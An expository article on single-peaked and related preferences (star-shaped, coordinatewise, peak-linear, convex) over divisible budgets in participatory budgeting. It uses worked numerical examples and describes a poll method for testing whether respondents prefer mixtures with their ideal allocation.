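# Single-peaked preferences over divisible budgets: how to define them, test them with poll questions, and use them to choose a voting rule

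## Budget splits, ideal allocations and single-peaked preferences with two categories

Budget aggregation combines many people's opinions about how to divide a fixed sum into one division. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions from their members' preferences. Its best-known application is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on part of a city's spending. The practice began in Brazil, and Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, counted more than 3,000 cities that had tried it. Most of those votes are on whole projects, which a city either funds or drops, whereas budget aggregation deals with money that can be divided in any proportion. The same mathematics applies to the hours of a conference or a country's mix of energy sources.

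Choosing a good rule for combining people's opinions requires an assumption about how they feel about budgets other than their favourite. A long-standing assumption is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite budget and likes other budgets less the farther they are from it.

Suppose five residents of a town have to divide a surplus between a clinic (category A) and road repairs (category B). Each writes down the percentage they would give the clinic, and the answers are 20, 30, 40, 70 and 100. A voting rule turns these five numbers into one budget. One simple rule is to take the average, which gives 52% to the clinic and 48% to the roads. Whether this rule is sensible depends on what the residents think of a 52% share for the clinic, which none of them proposed, and on whether they answered honestly.

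### Allocations and mixtures

An allocation is a split of the whole budget, written as percentages that sum to 100. For example, (52, 48) is an allocation, but (60, 50) is not because it exceeds the budget. A person's ideal allocation, written p and called the peak in many papers, is the one they like best, so the resident who wrote 70 has p = (70, 30). The standard model assumes that each person has exactly one ideal. It does not fit someone who would be equally happy with anything from 40 to 60 for the clinic, and that person's answer to a poll that requires a single ideal will be rather arbitrary.

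With two categories, the second number is always 100 minus the first, so an allocation is a point on a line from 0 to 100. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) describe this case as essentially one-dimensional, so they gave respondents in their Israeli polls at least three categories.

A mixture is a weighted average of two allocations. If λ is the weight on the ideal p, the mixture of p with another allocation q is λp + (1−λ)q, calculated separately for each category. For example, if p = (70, 30), q = (10, 90) and λ = 0.25, the clinic gets 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 10 = 25, so the mixture is (25, 75). With λ = 0.5 it is (40, 60), and with λ = 0.75 it is (55, 45). As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from q to p and always spends the whole budget. The same formula works with more categories, so the half-and-half mixture of (50,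 30, 20) and (10, 60, 30) is (30, 45, 25).

### Preferences, and the numbers that stand in for them

A preference is a ranking of allocations in which, for any two, the person likes one better or likes both equally. Rankings are awkward to calculate with, so theorists represent them with a utility function, which gives every allocation a number and gives a higher number to whichever of two allocations the person prefers.

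For the resident whose ideal clinic share is 70, one possible utility function is minus the distance between the clinic's share and 70. An outcome of 52 then has utility −18 and an outcome of 40 has utility −30, so the resident prefers 52. Minus the squared distance gives −324 and −900, which puts the two outcomes in the same order. Both functions represent the same preference, so no question of the form "Which of these budgets do you prefer?" can distinguish them, and the −18 does not measure an amount of unhappiness.

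Amster and colleagues write utility as U(p, q), where p is the person's ideal allocation and q is the actual one. This separates the ideal, which varies between people, from the way they judge departures from it, which they might share. For example, U could be minus the distance between p and q, a formula that works equally well for the resident at 20 and the resident at 70. A pollster can simply ask for p, but finding out about U is harder.

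### Single-peaked along a line

With two categories, let p now stand for the clinic's share in a person's ideal. The preference is single-peaked if, of any two allocations on the same side of p, the person prefers the one nearer to p. In symbols, the person prefers y to x whenever x < y ≤ p or p ≤ y < x. The resident at 70 would therefore rather have 60 than 50, 50 than 10, and 80 than 95. The name comes from the graph of utility against the clinic's share, which rises up to p and falls after it.

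Some authors allow the graph to have flat stretches. Arribillaga and Massó (2014), in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, require only that the nearer allocation be at least as good, and *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) has a similar definition. Under this weaker definition, the resident whose ideal is 70 may consider 10 and 20 equally bad. The strict version is more useful for a poll because it predicts an answer whenever both allocations are on the same side of the ideal.

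Strict single-peakedness can also be stated in terms of mixtures. If x < y < p, then y is the mixture of p and x with weight λ = (y − x)/(p − x) on the ideal p. For x = 10, y = 40 and p = 70, the weight is 30/60, or one half. So the allocations nearer to the ideal than x, on the same side, are exactly the mixtures of x with the ideal, and a preference is strictly single-peaked when mixing any other allocation with the ideal improves it. Theorists call preferences with this property star-shaped. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) points out that star-shaped and single-peaked preferences coincide with two categories. With three or more, "nearer" needs its own definition.

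Single-peakedness does not determine how a person ranks allocations on opposite sides of their ideal. For example, two people with single-peaked preferences and the same ideal, (80, 20) for the clinic and the roads, can disagree about whether (65, 35) is better than (90, 10). One measures distance in percentage points and prefers (90, 10), which is 10 points from the ideal, to (65, 35), which is 15 points away. The other judges each allocation by the category that gets the smaller share of its ideal amount. That category is the clinic under (65, 35), with 81% of its ideal amount, and the roads under (90, 10), with only half, so this person prefers (65, 35).

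Much of the theory assumes more than single-peakedness, often that people rank budgets by ℓ1 distance, the sum over categories of the absolute differences from their ideal. As Freeman and colleagues note, this makes a voter indifferent between any two points equally far from the ideal, such as 70 and 90 for someone whose ideal is 80, though single-peakedness alone does not require that indifference.

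### A reasonable person who breaks the rule

Dana's ideal is (50, 50). She thinks the clinic needs at least 40% of the surplus to hire a doctor, and a clinic without a doctor is useless to her. So she prefers (0, 100), which gives everything to the roads, to (30, 70), which spends 30% on a clinic without a doctor.

Both allocations are on the same side of her ideal, and (30, 70) is closer to it, so her preference is not single-peaked. Mixing (0, 100) with her ideal at λ = 0.6 gives (30, 70), which she likes less than (0, 100). Her utility falls as the clinic's share decreases from 50 towards 40, drops sharply just below 40, and then rises as the share decreases to 0, so its graph has two peaks.

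Dana's ranking is complete and consistent, and it will be familiar to anyone who has dealt with a project that has a minimum workable size. Epple and Romano (2012), in *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers*, describe a household that may like a middling level of public school spending less than either high spending or private schooling. That household is choosing a total rather than shares, but its preference has the same shape.

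### One person's preference, or a whole group's

So far "single-peaked" has described one person's preference along a fixed line, the clinic's share from 0 to 100. Duncan Black, the Scottish economist who introduced the idea in 1948, was interested in committees, and in his tradition the term describes a group. Grofman's *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* defines a set of preferences as single-peaked if the options can be put in one order so that every member's preference, drawn as a graph, has a single peak.

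Single-peakedness restricts preferences only when a single ordering of the options has to fit every person. For one person and a finite list of options, some ordering always works, because we can line the options up from that person's best to worst.

Put Dana on a committee with two neighbours, Omar and Ruth, and let them vote on three possible shares for the clinic.

| Resident | Ideal share for the clinic | Best | Middle | Worst |
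|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Omar | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Ruth | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0 |

Omar and Ruth have single-peaked preferences on the line from 0 to 100, but Dana does not. No other ordering of 0, 30 and 50 makes all three voters single-peaked. In any ordering of three options, a person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one last, because it is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and one of the ends. Here each of the three options is somebody's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle.

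Dana and Ruth prefer 50 to 0, Dana and Omar prefer 0 to 30, and Omar and Ruth prefer 30 to 50. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, so whatever the committee picks, two of its three members prefer another option. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) explain in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that such cycles are impossible in a group with single-peaked preferences, which is why Black cared about the condition.

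Black expected single-peakedness to hold mainly where the options are numerical quantities. Vlek's 2009 lecture slides, *Duncan Black*, give the legal school-leaving age as an example, and a two-category budget is another. Budget splits are already ordered by the share that goes to one category, so we only need to check whether each person's preferences are single-peaked along that order. More generally, Elkind and colleagues note that the group condition reduces to separate conditions on individuals once the order is fixed, but not while it is still open. A poll about budgets can therefore test the assumption one respondent at a time. If the options have no natural order, as with candidates for mayor, we have to examine the whole group's rankings together.

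### Why the designer of a rule cares

Black assumed that committee members vote sincerely, but a town cannot assume this of its voters. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda made the same assumption as Black. Grofman quotes his answer to the problem of insincere ballots: "My scheme is only intended for honest men."

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their ideal. In *Voting in Divisible Settings*, Suksompong and Teh require that, whatever the other voters report, a voter's true utility from reporting honestly be at least as high as from reporting anything else. As Arribillaga and Massó stress, a voter therefore doesn't need any beliefs about the other ballots to see that honesty is best. Other papers call such rules truthful or incentive compatible. A strategyproof rule isn't necessarily a good one, since a rule that ignores the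 ballots and always returns (50, 50) is also strategyproof.

The average is not strategyproof. In the town with ideals of 20, 30, 40, 70 and 100, honest reports give the clinic 52. If the resident at 70 reports 100 instead, the total rises from 260 to 290 and the average from 52 to 58. Since 58 lies between 52 and 70, any voter with single-peaked preferences and an ideal of 70 prefers it to 52. The resident would have to report 160 to bring the average to 70, which the ballot does not allow, so reporting 100 gives the resident the best possible result.

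Under the average, though, a voter needs some idea of how the others will vote to know whether exaggerating will help. Had the other four reported 80, 90, 100 and 100, an honest report of 70 would have produced an average of 88, while an exaggerated report of 100 would have produced 94, which is further from the voter's ideal.

The other residents can exaggerate too. Those at 20, 30 and 40 all want less than 52 for the clinic, so they can report 0, while the resident at 100 is already at the limit. If everyone exaggerates, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, and the average is 40. No resident can then get a better result by changing their own report. The clinic's share is 12 points below the average of what residents want, and the ballots no longer contain most of the information the town asked for. In a large electorate each voter has little effect (among 5,000 voters, reporting 100 instead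 of 70 moves the average by 0.006 points), but exaggerating still helps, and an organised group can do it together.

Suksompong and Teh report that, in a comparison of rules on many desirable properties, the average satisfied most of them. But the argument that it is manipulable assumes only that a voter whose ideal is 70 prefers 58 to 52, so Brandt and colleagues judge the average highly manipulable under almost any reasonable account of preferences.

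Single-peakedness matters more when the designer wants a better rule. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if voters may have any preferences over three or more options, every non-trivial voting rule is open to manipulation. Elkind and colleagues treat single-peakedness as the most famous way to avoid this problem. When preferences are single-peaked, the designer can tell from a voter's ideal which way that voter would like to move the outcome. If the outcome is 20, a voter whose ideal is 50 would like a move to 30 and dislike a move to 10.

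Dana's ideal is also 50, but she sees any clinic money below 40 as wasted, so she would rather the clinic get 10 than 20. Suppose the other four residents report 0, 10, 20 and 20. If Dana truthfully reports 50, the average is 20. A voter with single-peaked preferences and the same ideal would report 100 to raise the average to 30, while Dana would report 0 to lower it to 10. A designer who sees only ideals cannot tell these two voters apart. Using the median, the middle reported number, does not solve the problem. It is strategyproof for single-peaked voters, but Dana can still lower the result from 20 to 10 by reporting 0 instead of 50.

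## Definitions of single-peakedness for three or more categories

Dividing a budget among three categories means choosing two numbers instead of one, so the possible allocations form a triangle rather than a line. Each corner gives everything to one category, each side gives nothing to one category, and an ideal such as (50, 30, 20) is a point inside. With two categories, any step towards the ideal brings both categories closer to their ideal amounts. With three, a step can bring one category closer to its ideal amount while moving another further away, so whether the new allocation is nearer to the ideal can depend on how distance is measured.

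Amster and colleagues illustrate this with a person whose ideal is (50, 30, 20) and three other allocations, (41, 30, 29), (43, 40, 17) and (43, 26, 31). In any pair of these three, each allocation is closer to the ideal than the other in at least one category, so which of the three the person likes best depends on how they trade off the categories. The table applies six formulas that researchers use to model this trade-off. The gap in category j is gⱼ = |pⱼ − qⱼ|, where pⱼ is the ideal amount and qⱼ is the actual amount.

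| Model | Formula | (41, 30, 29) | (43, 40, 17) | (43, 26, 31) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 distance | sum of the gⱼ | **18** | 20 | 22 | lower |
| ℓ2 distance | square root of the sum of the gⱼ² | 12.73 | **12.57** | 13.64 | lower |
| ℓ∞ distance | largest gⱼ | **9** | 10 | 11 | lower |
| Leontief | smallest qⱼ/pⱼ | 0.82 | 0.85 | **0.86** | higher |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | sum of pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) | 0.0249 | **0.0216** | 0.0307 | lower |
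| Cosine similarity | sum of pⱼqⱼ, divided by the lengths of p and q | 0.9789 | **0.9791** | 0.9754 | higher |

So ℓ1, ℓ2 and Leontief each pick a different allocation. With three categories, the ℓ∞ distance always agrees with ℓ1. The gaps above the ideal must add up to the same total as the gaps below it, so the largest gap equals the other two combined and is half the ℓ1 distance.

ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory, where it compares probability distributions. In the table it uses shares written as fractions, and it grows without limit as a category with a positive ideal amount approaches zero funding. Cosine similarity treats the two allocations as arrows and measures the angle between them.

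Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains*, the journal version of their 2024 paper, argue for Leontief utility with an example about dividing conference time between three countries. If someone's ideal is (10, 40, 50), then (0, 45, 55) is quite acceptable by ℓ1 distance because it is only 20 points away, even though the first country gets no time. Leontief utility gives that outcome zero, the lowest possible score. The same problem affects every distance that depends only on the sizes of the gaps between the ideal and the outcome. If the ideal for four districts is (40, 40, 10, 10), any such distance puts (50, 30, 10, 10) and (40, 40, 20, 0) equally far from it, although the second leaves a district with nothing.

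We can require a property that many formulas share instead of choosing one formula. Four such properties are relevant here, and they differ in how many pairs of allocations they let us rank.

### Star-shaped preferences

Star-shapedness, the requirement that mixing any allocation with the ideal improves it, is the most cautious of the four, since it compares allocations only when they lie on the same straight line to the ideal. In symbols, for every allocation q other than the ideal p and every λ between 0 and 1,

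U(p, p) > U(p, λp + (1−λ)q) > U(p, q).

Suppose a person's ideal is (40, 30, 30) and q is (70, 10, 20). An equal mix of the two is (55, 20, 25), which the person must prefer to q if their preferences are star-shaped.

Border and Jordan gave this definition in a 1981 working paper and published it in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters* (1983). Their alternatives were all the points of Euclidean space, with no budget constraint, but the definition applies unchanged to budgets because a weighted average of two allocations also spends the whole budget.

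All six models in the table are star-shaped. For the three distances, mixing q with the ideal p multiplies every gap, and therefore the distance, by 1−λ. Under Leontief utility, mixing changes a score of u to λ + (1−λ)u, which is larger because u is below 1 everywhere except at the ideal. For cosine similarity, the arrow for the mixture lies between the arrows for q and p, so it makes a smaller angle with p. Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfies a stronger condition, described below.

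A preference based on distance from the ideal isn't always star-shaped. Brandt and colleagues give the example of the trivial distance, which is 0 between identical allocations and 1 between any two different ones. Someone who judges budgets this way finds every allocation other than the ideal equally bad, so moving only part of the way toward the ideal is no improvement. Some papers would still call this preference star-shaped. Brandt and colleagues mention a weaker definition by Braga de Freitas and coauthors, which this preference meets. It requires that, for every allocation q, the set of allocations at least as good as q contains a point that can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight line that stays within the set.

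### Coordinatewise single-peaked preferences

Star-shapedness leaves most pairs of allocations unranked. With the ideal still at (40, 30, 30), for example, it does not rank (60, 20, 20) against (70, 10, 20). The allocation (60, 20, 20) is 10 points closer to the ideal in each of the first two categories and the same in the third, but it is not on the line from (70, 10, 20) to the ideal.

A budget r is nearer than q to the peak p if, in every category j, either qⱼ ≤ rⱼ ≤ pⱼ or qⱼ ≥ rⱼ ≥ pⱼ, and rⱼ differs from qⱼ in at least one category. A preference with peak p is coordinatewise single-peaked if U(p, r) > U(p, q) whenever r is nearer than q to p. Amster and colleagues call such preferences multi-dimensional single-peaked.

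The condition applies only when no category crosses its ideal amount. If the ideal is (40, 30, 30), moving from (70, 10, 20) to (45, 20, 35) cuts the ℓ1 distance from 60 to 20, but the third category goes from 10 points too little to 5 points too much. A person may mind overspending on that category far more than underspending, so the definition does not rank the two budgets.

Coordinatewise single-peakedness demands much more than star-shapedness. Suppose allocations come in steps of five points and a person's ideal is (40, 30, 30). Apart from the ideal, star-shapedness requires them to prefer only (55, 20, 25) to (70, 10, 20). Coordinatewise single-peakedness requires them to prefer 13 allocations to it, which are all the others that give the second category between 10 and 30 points and the third between 20 and 30. The two conditions require the same preferences when one category already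 has its ideal amount, as in (60, 10, 30), because the only way to get nearer to the ideal is then along the straight line.

Coordinatewise single-peakedness implies star-shapedness. For an ideal budget p, another budget q and 0 < λ < 1, the mixture λp + (1−λ)q gives category j the amount pⱼ + (1−λ)(qⱼ − pⱼ). The mixture's gap from the ideal in each category is 1−λ times q's gap, in the same direction, so the voter prefers the mixture to q and the ideal to the mixture.

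Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993) defined a multidimensional analogue of single-peakedness in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) adapted it to continuous quantities in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*. Their condition requires that, for any option q, a voter prefers every other point in the smallest box containing q and the voter's ideal to q itself. Their theory does not cover budgets over three categories, because it assumes that the set of options has volume, and these budgets form a flat triangle in the space of three amounts.

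The definition has to cover all three categories, even though the first two determine the third, because dropping the third changes the condition. If a person's ideal is (40, 30, 30), a definition covering only the first two categories would require them to prefer (50, 30, 20) to (50, 20, 30), since the first category is the same in both and the second is at its ideal only in (50, 30, 20). But the third category is 10 points below its ideal in that allocation and at its ideal in the other. Preferences based on ℓ1 distance would fail this definition because they rate the two allocations equally.

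A sensible preference can be star-shaped and still violate the coordinatewise condition. Suppose Noa wants a city to spend 40% on the centre and 30% on each of two outer districts, north and south, and thinks it important to treat the outer districts equally. Her disutility is the gap between the centre's share and 40%, plus three times the gap between the north's and south's shares. Writing budgets as (centre, north, south), she gives (60, 20, 20) a disutility of 20 and (50, 20, 30) a disutility of 10 + 30 = 40. She therefore prefers (60, 20, 20), which violates the coordinatewise condition because (50, 20, 30) is closer to her ideal in two categories and equally close in the third. Her preference is star-shaped because mixing any budget with her ideal shrinks both parts of her disutility by the same factor.

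Border and Jordan exclude people like Noa by assuming separable preferences, meaning that how a person ranks two amounts for one category does not depend on the amounts for the others. Barberà and colleagues noted in 1998 that, in Border and Jordan's setting, all preferences that are both star-shaped and separable satisfy the box condition, but so do some that are not.

Leontief utility also fails the coordinatewise condition, but only because it can score two allocations equally when one is nearer the ideal. With an ideal of (40, 30, 30), for example, (20, 30, 50) is nearer than (20, 25, 55), since it gives the second category its full 30 and reduces the excess in the third. Both score 0.5, because Leontief utility is the smallest ratio of a category's amount to its ideal amount, and the first category gets half its ideal in each. The nearer allocation never scores lower, because moving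 nearer cannot reduce the smallest ratio. Noa, by contrast, prefers the farther allocation.

### Peak-linear preferences

Peak-linearity restricts a person in a different way, by asking their priorities to stay the same whether a budget is far from the ideal or close to it. Amster and colleagues define it through rankings. For any allocations q and r and any λ from 0 up to but not including 1,

U(p, λp + (1−λ)q) ≥ U(p, λp + (1−λ)r) exactly when U(p, q) ≥ U(p, r).

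Suppose a person whose ideal is (40, 30, 30) prefers (20, 30, 50) to (70, 10, 20). Mixing each half and half with the ideal gives (30, 30, 40) and (55, 20, 25), and the person must prefer (30, 30, 40). The same must hold for every other weight λ on the ideal except λ = 1, where both mixtures are the ideal itself.

Brandt and colleagues use a numerical definition:

U(p, λp + (1−λ)q) = λU(p, p) + (1−λ)U(p, q).

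Under this definition, a move halfway to the ideal must bring exactly half of the possible gain in utility. Any utility function that satisfies it also satisfies the ranking version, since the right-hand side rises with U(p, q). The converse is false, because squared ℓ2 distance satisfies only the ranking version. If the ideal is (50, 30, 20), the allocation (41, 30, 29) has a squared distance of 162, and the point halfway to the ideal, (45.5, 30, 24.5), has a squared distance of 40.5, which is a quarter of 162 instead of half. Squared distance still satisfies the ranking version because it ranks all allocations exactly as ordinary ℓ2 distance does, and ℓ2 distance satisfies both definitions. Poll answers reveal only rankings, so Amster and colleagues needed a definition that uses only rankings.

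Under the numerical definition, a person's utility at the ideal and along the edge of the triangle determines their utility everywhere else, because every allocation lies on a straight line from the ideal to some point on the edge. Leontief utility is the case where the ideal has utility 1 and, if the ideal gives all three categories a positive amount, every point on the edge has utility 0.

Preferences based on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal are not peak-linear. Amster and colleagues take an ideal of (80, 20) and compare (50, 50), with a divergence of 0.193, and (97, 3), with 0.225. The first is better because (97, 3) leaves the second category almost nothing. Mixing both with the ideal at λ = 0.9 reverses the order, giving (77, 23), with a divergence of 0.0026, and (81.7, 18.3), with 0.0009. Neither category is now close to zero, so the budget that moves less from the ideal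 is better. Many people may well have non-peak-linear preferences like these, tolerating small cuts to a service but dreading its near-closure.

Peak-linearity implies star-shapedness if utility is continuous, meaning that very similar allocations have very similar utilities. The argument, from Amster and colleagues, is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that for some q and λ the mixture q₁ = λp + (1−λ)q is no better than q.
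2. Mix both q₁ and q with the ideal again, using the same λ. Peak-linearity preserves the ranking, so the new mixture q₂ is no better than q₁.
3. Repeating this gives a sequence q, q₁, q₂, … in which utility never rises, while the allocations get as close to p as we like.
4. By continuity, their utilities approach that of p. So p is no better than q, which contradicts the assumption that p is the unique favourite.

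The last step of the argument fails without continuity, and the all-or-nothing person is a counterexample. That person is indifferent among all non-ideal budgets, and mixing leaves them indifferent, so the ranking definition holds although no mixture helps. The numerical definition does not need continuity because λU(p, p) + (1−λ)U(p, q) is larger than U(p, q).

Neither peak-linearity nor coordinatewise single-peakedness implies the other. Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is coordinatewise single-peaked but not peak-linear. It meets the coordinatewise condition because a small extra amount for category j improves the score at a rate of pⱼ/qⱼ, which is above 1 for categories below their ideal and below 1 for categories above it. Moving closer to the ideal in the coordinatewise sense only shifts money from categories above their ideal to categories below it, so it always improves the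 score.

Conversely, Leontief utility and Noa's preference are peak-linear but not coordinatewise single-peaked. Amster and colleagues use ℓ∞ distance as their example, but the two points they compare, (2, 2) and (1, 2), have different totals and so cannot both be splits of one budget. Their conclusion still holds, because Leontief utility gives an example with two points that have the same total.

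### Convex preferences

Economists usually assume that preferences are convex, which means that if a person likes allocations r and s at least as much as q, they also like every weighted average of r and s at least as much as q. Under strict convexity, they must like the average strictly more than q whenever r and s differ and both have positive weight. Convexity covers averages of any two allocations, whereas star-shapedness only covers averages with the ideal.

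Strict convexity implies star-shapedness. If r is the ideal and s is q itself, the person likes both at least as much as q, so any mixture of the two is strictly better than q.

Convex preferences need not be star-shaped. Brandt and colleagues point out that they need not even have a unique favourite, since a person who finds all budgets equally good has convex preferences. The all-or-nothing person has convex preferences and a unique favourite, but not star-shaped preferences. Brandt and colleagues concentrate on three models, ℓ1, ℓ∞ and Leontief, in which preferences are star-shaped and convex but not strictly convex. For example, if the ideal is (40, 30, 30), then (50, 20, 30) and (50, 30, 20) are both at ℓ1 distance 20, and so is their average, (50, 25, 25).

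Star-shaped preferences also need not be convex. For example, a person with the same ideal might have a disutility equal to the sum of the square roots of the gaps. The first few points of change to a category then add the most disutility, as they might for someone who thinks that any change to a department's budget sets off a disruptive reorganisation.

| Allocation | Gaps | Disutility |
|---|---|---|
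| (50, 20, 30) | 10, 10, 0 | √10 + √10 = 6.32 |
| (40, 20, 40) | 0, 10, 10 | √10 + √10 = 6.32 |
| Average: (45, 20, 35) | 5, 10, 5 | √5 + √10 + √5 = 7.63 |

The person is indifferent between the first two allocations and likes their average less than either, because the average differs from the ideal in all three departments. Mixing any allocation with the ideal multiplies the disutility by √(1−λ), so the preference is star-shaped and peak-linear. It is also coordinatewise single-peaked, because shrinking any gap lowers the sum. So even peak-linearity and coordinatewise single-peakedness together, each stronger than star-shapedness, do not imply convexity.

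By these implications, if a person really prefers some q to its mixture with their ideal, their preference is not star-shaped, coordinatewise single-peaked or convex, and if their utility is continuous, it is not peak-linear either. Answers in favour of mixtures, however many, support only star-shapedness.

### What is left of the differences with two categories

With two categories, coordinatewise single-peakedness and star-shapedness are both equivalent to single-peakedness. Any excess in one category is an equal shortfall in the other, so the only way to get closer to the ideal in both categories without passing it is to move straight towards it.

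Strict convexity belongs in this group too. If a person likes two different shares at least as much as q, then any share strictly between the two is closer to the ideal than at least one of them, on the same side, so the person prefers it to q.

Peak-linearity is still a stronger condition than single-peakedness. Under peak-linearity, someone who thinks that 20 points too few for the clinic is exactly as bad as 10 too many must also think that 10 too few is exactly as bad as 5 too many. The Kullback–Leibler example, which has only two categories, shows that a single-peaked preference need not meet this requirement.

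### Which models satisfy which definitions

The next table sorts the six models for budgets with three or more categories. The entries for Kullback–Leibler divergence and cosine similarity assume that the ideal budget gives every category a positive amount.

| Model | Star-shaped | Coordinatewise single-peaked | Peak-linear (by ranking) | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | yes | yes | yes | yes, not strictly |
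| ℓ2 | yes | yes | yes | strictly |
| ℓ∞ | yes | with three categories only | yes | yes, not strictly |
| Leontief | yes | no, because of ties | yes | yes, not strictly |
| Kullback–Leibler | yes | yes | no | strictly |
| Cosine similarity | yes | with three categories only | no | strictly |

Many people would give some categories more weight than others, but the ℓ1 and ℓ2 rows stay the same as long as every weight is positive.

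ℓ∞ passes the coordinatewise test with three categories because it is then half the ℓ1 distance. With four, the largest gap can stay fixed while others shrink. If the ideal is (25, 25, 25, 25), both (45, 35, 10, 10) and (45, 30, 10, 15) have a largest gap of 20, although the second is nearer.

Amster and colleagues prove star-shapedness for cosine similarity and give a four-category example in which peak-linearity fails. With an ideal of (40, 30, 20, 10), the allocation (5, 85, 5, 5) scores 0.620 and (5, 20, 30, 45) scores 0.584. When both allocations are moved halfway to the ideal, the order reverses, and the first scores 0.849 while the second scores 0.883.

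Once there are four categories, cosine similarity can also fall when a budget moves closer to the ideal in some categories and stays the same in the others. For example, if the ideal is (60, 5, 30, 5), moving from (45, 20, 29, 6) to (45, 20, 30, 5) brings the last two categories to their ideal amounts and leaves the others unchanged, but lowers the similarity from 0.9546 to 0.9541.

This cannot happen with three categories. Write the amounts as fractions of the budget, and suppose that category i is a above its ideal and category j is b below. Moving a little money from i to j then changes the similarity in the direction of

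a(pⱼ + qₖ − 3pⱼqₖ) + b(pᵢ + qₖ − 3pᵢqₖ),

where k is the third category. A bracket can be negative only if both of the shares in it exceed one half. In the second bracket that is impossible, because category i already has more than pᵢ, and i and k would together exceed the budget. If the first bracket is negative, then k has more than its ideal, which makes b larger than a. The two brackets also have a positive sum in that case, so the whole expression is still positive.

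## How to build a question that mixes the ideal with a random allocation

Every model in the last table is star-shaped, and star-shapedness is the easiest of the four properties to turn into a poll question. If a person's preferences are star-shaped, they prefer a mixture of their ideal p and any other allocation q to q itself, at every weight λ between 0 and 1. A pollster can therefore fix one q and one λ and predict that the person will choose the mixture over q. Amster and colleagues built their question on this prediction. The pollster has to know the person's ideal but nothing else about their utility, because the prediction is the same for every star-shaped utility function.

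If someone chooses q, that counts against star-shapedness and the stronger conditions that imply it. Choosing the mixture is consistent with star-shapedness, but also with many preferences that violate it in other comparisons.

Each question has two possible answers, so ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Only one pattern, choosing the mixture every time, is fully consistent with star-shapedness.

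No finite number of such answers can prove that a person's preference is star-shaped. Someone who ranks budgets by ℓ2 distance from their ideal will choose the mixture in every question. If the same person also detested every allocation in a small circle that contained none of the allocations in the questions, their answers would be the same. But their preference would no longer be star-shaped, because a step towards the ideal that enters the circle would make things worse.

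### The published algorithm

1. The respondent enters an ideal allocation p. The interface asks for multiples of 5 that sum to 100 and for money in at least two categories.
2. For each weight λ from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, the computer draws a fresh random allocation q.
3. It computes the mixture λp + (1−λ)q, category by category.
4. It shows q and the mixture side by side, in random order, and the respondent has to choose one. There is no button for "equally good".

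The loop that Amster and colleagues print runs through the nine weights once, so it produces nine questions, which is one too few. Their worked example and their counts of answers have ten, because they include two questions at λ = 0.5, each with its own q.

Suppose the ideal is (30, 40, 30), the computer draws q = (50, 30, 20), and λ is 0.5. The respondent then chooses between q and its mixture with the ideal, (40, 35, 25). The table gives all ten rows that Amster and colleagues work out for this ideal. The last two columns, added here, show how many percentage points must change category to get from q to the mixture and from the mixture to the ideal.

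| λ | Random allocation q | Mixture | Points moved, q to mixture | Points moved, mixture to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (20, 60, 20) | (21, 58, 21) | 2 | 18 |
| 0.2 | (25, 35, 40) | (26, 36, 38) | 2 | 8 |
| 0.3 | (40, 20, 40) | (37, 26, 37) | 6 | 14 |
| 0.4 | (10, 70, 20) | (18, 58, 24) | 12 | 18 |
| 0.5 | (50, 30, 20) | (40, 35, 25) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | (60, 15, 25) | (45, 27.5, 27.5) | 15 | 15 |
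| 0.6 | (35, 45, 20) | (32, 42, 26) | 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | (40, 50, 10) | (33, 43, 24) | 14 | 6 |
| 0.8 | (20, 40, 40) | (28, 40, 32) | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | (45, 25, 30) | (31.5, 38.5, 30) | 13.5 | 1.5 |

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Amster and colleagues called this property "single-peaked" or "star-shaped", and concluded from the answers that a large majority of people have single-peaked utility. The October 2026 version uses the same formula and weights but calls the property star-shaped, and it has a separate question for coordinatewise single-peakedness. The 2025 finding therefore concerns only preferences along straight lines to the ideal, which with three or more categories is a weaker property than coordinatewise single-peakedness.

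### Choosing the weight

The distance in points between the two options is λ times the distance between q and the ideal, so the options are nearly the same when λ is small. Few people will have a view on (20, 60, 20) against (21, 58, 21), and the rest must still pick one, so some answers will be guesses. Poll respondents also chose the mixture least often at λ = 0.1.

When λ is large, the mixture is nearly the ideal. The interface shows respondents their ideal above the questions, so someone whose ideal is (30, 40, 30) can pick (31.5, 38.5, 30) over (45, 25, 30) by matching the numbers, which mostly shows that they can recognise their own budget.

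In principle, small weights can still reveal any violation that large weights reveal, given the right starting point. If a person prefers q to the point halfway to the ideal, at least one short step between those two points must make things worse, because a series of improvements cannot end in a loss. Large weights, however, can miss violations that small weights reveal. Dana's ideal, for example, is an even split between a clinic and roads. She thinks clinic money below 40% of the budget is wasted because it can't pay for a doctor, but she would rather have any clinic with a doctor than no clinic. If q gives the clinic nothing, its share in the mixtures rises from 5% to 45% as λ goes from 0.1 to 0.9. Dana chooses q for every λ up to 0.7 because those mixtures waste money. At 0.8 and 0.9 the clinic gets 40% and 45%, enough to pay for a doctor, so she chooses the mixture. A poll that used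 only these large weights would miss the violation.

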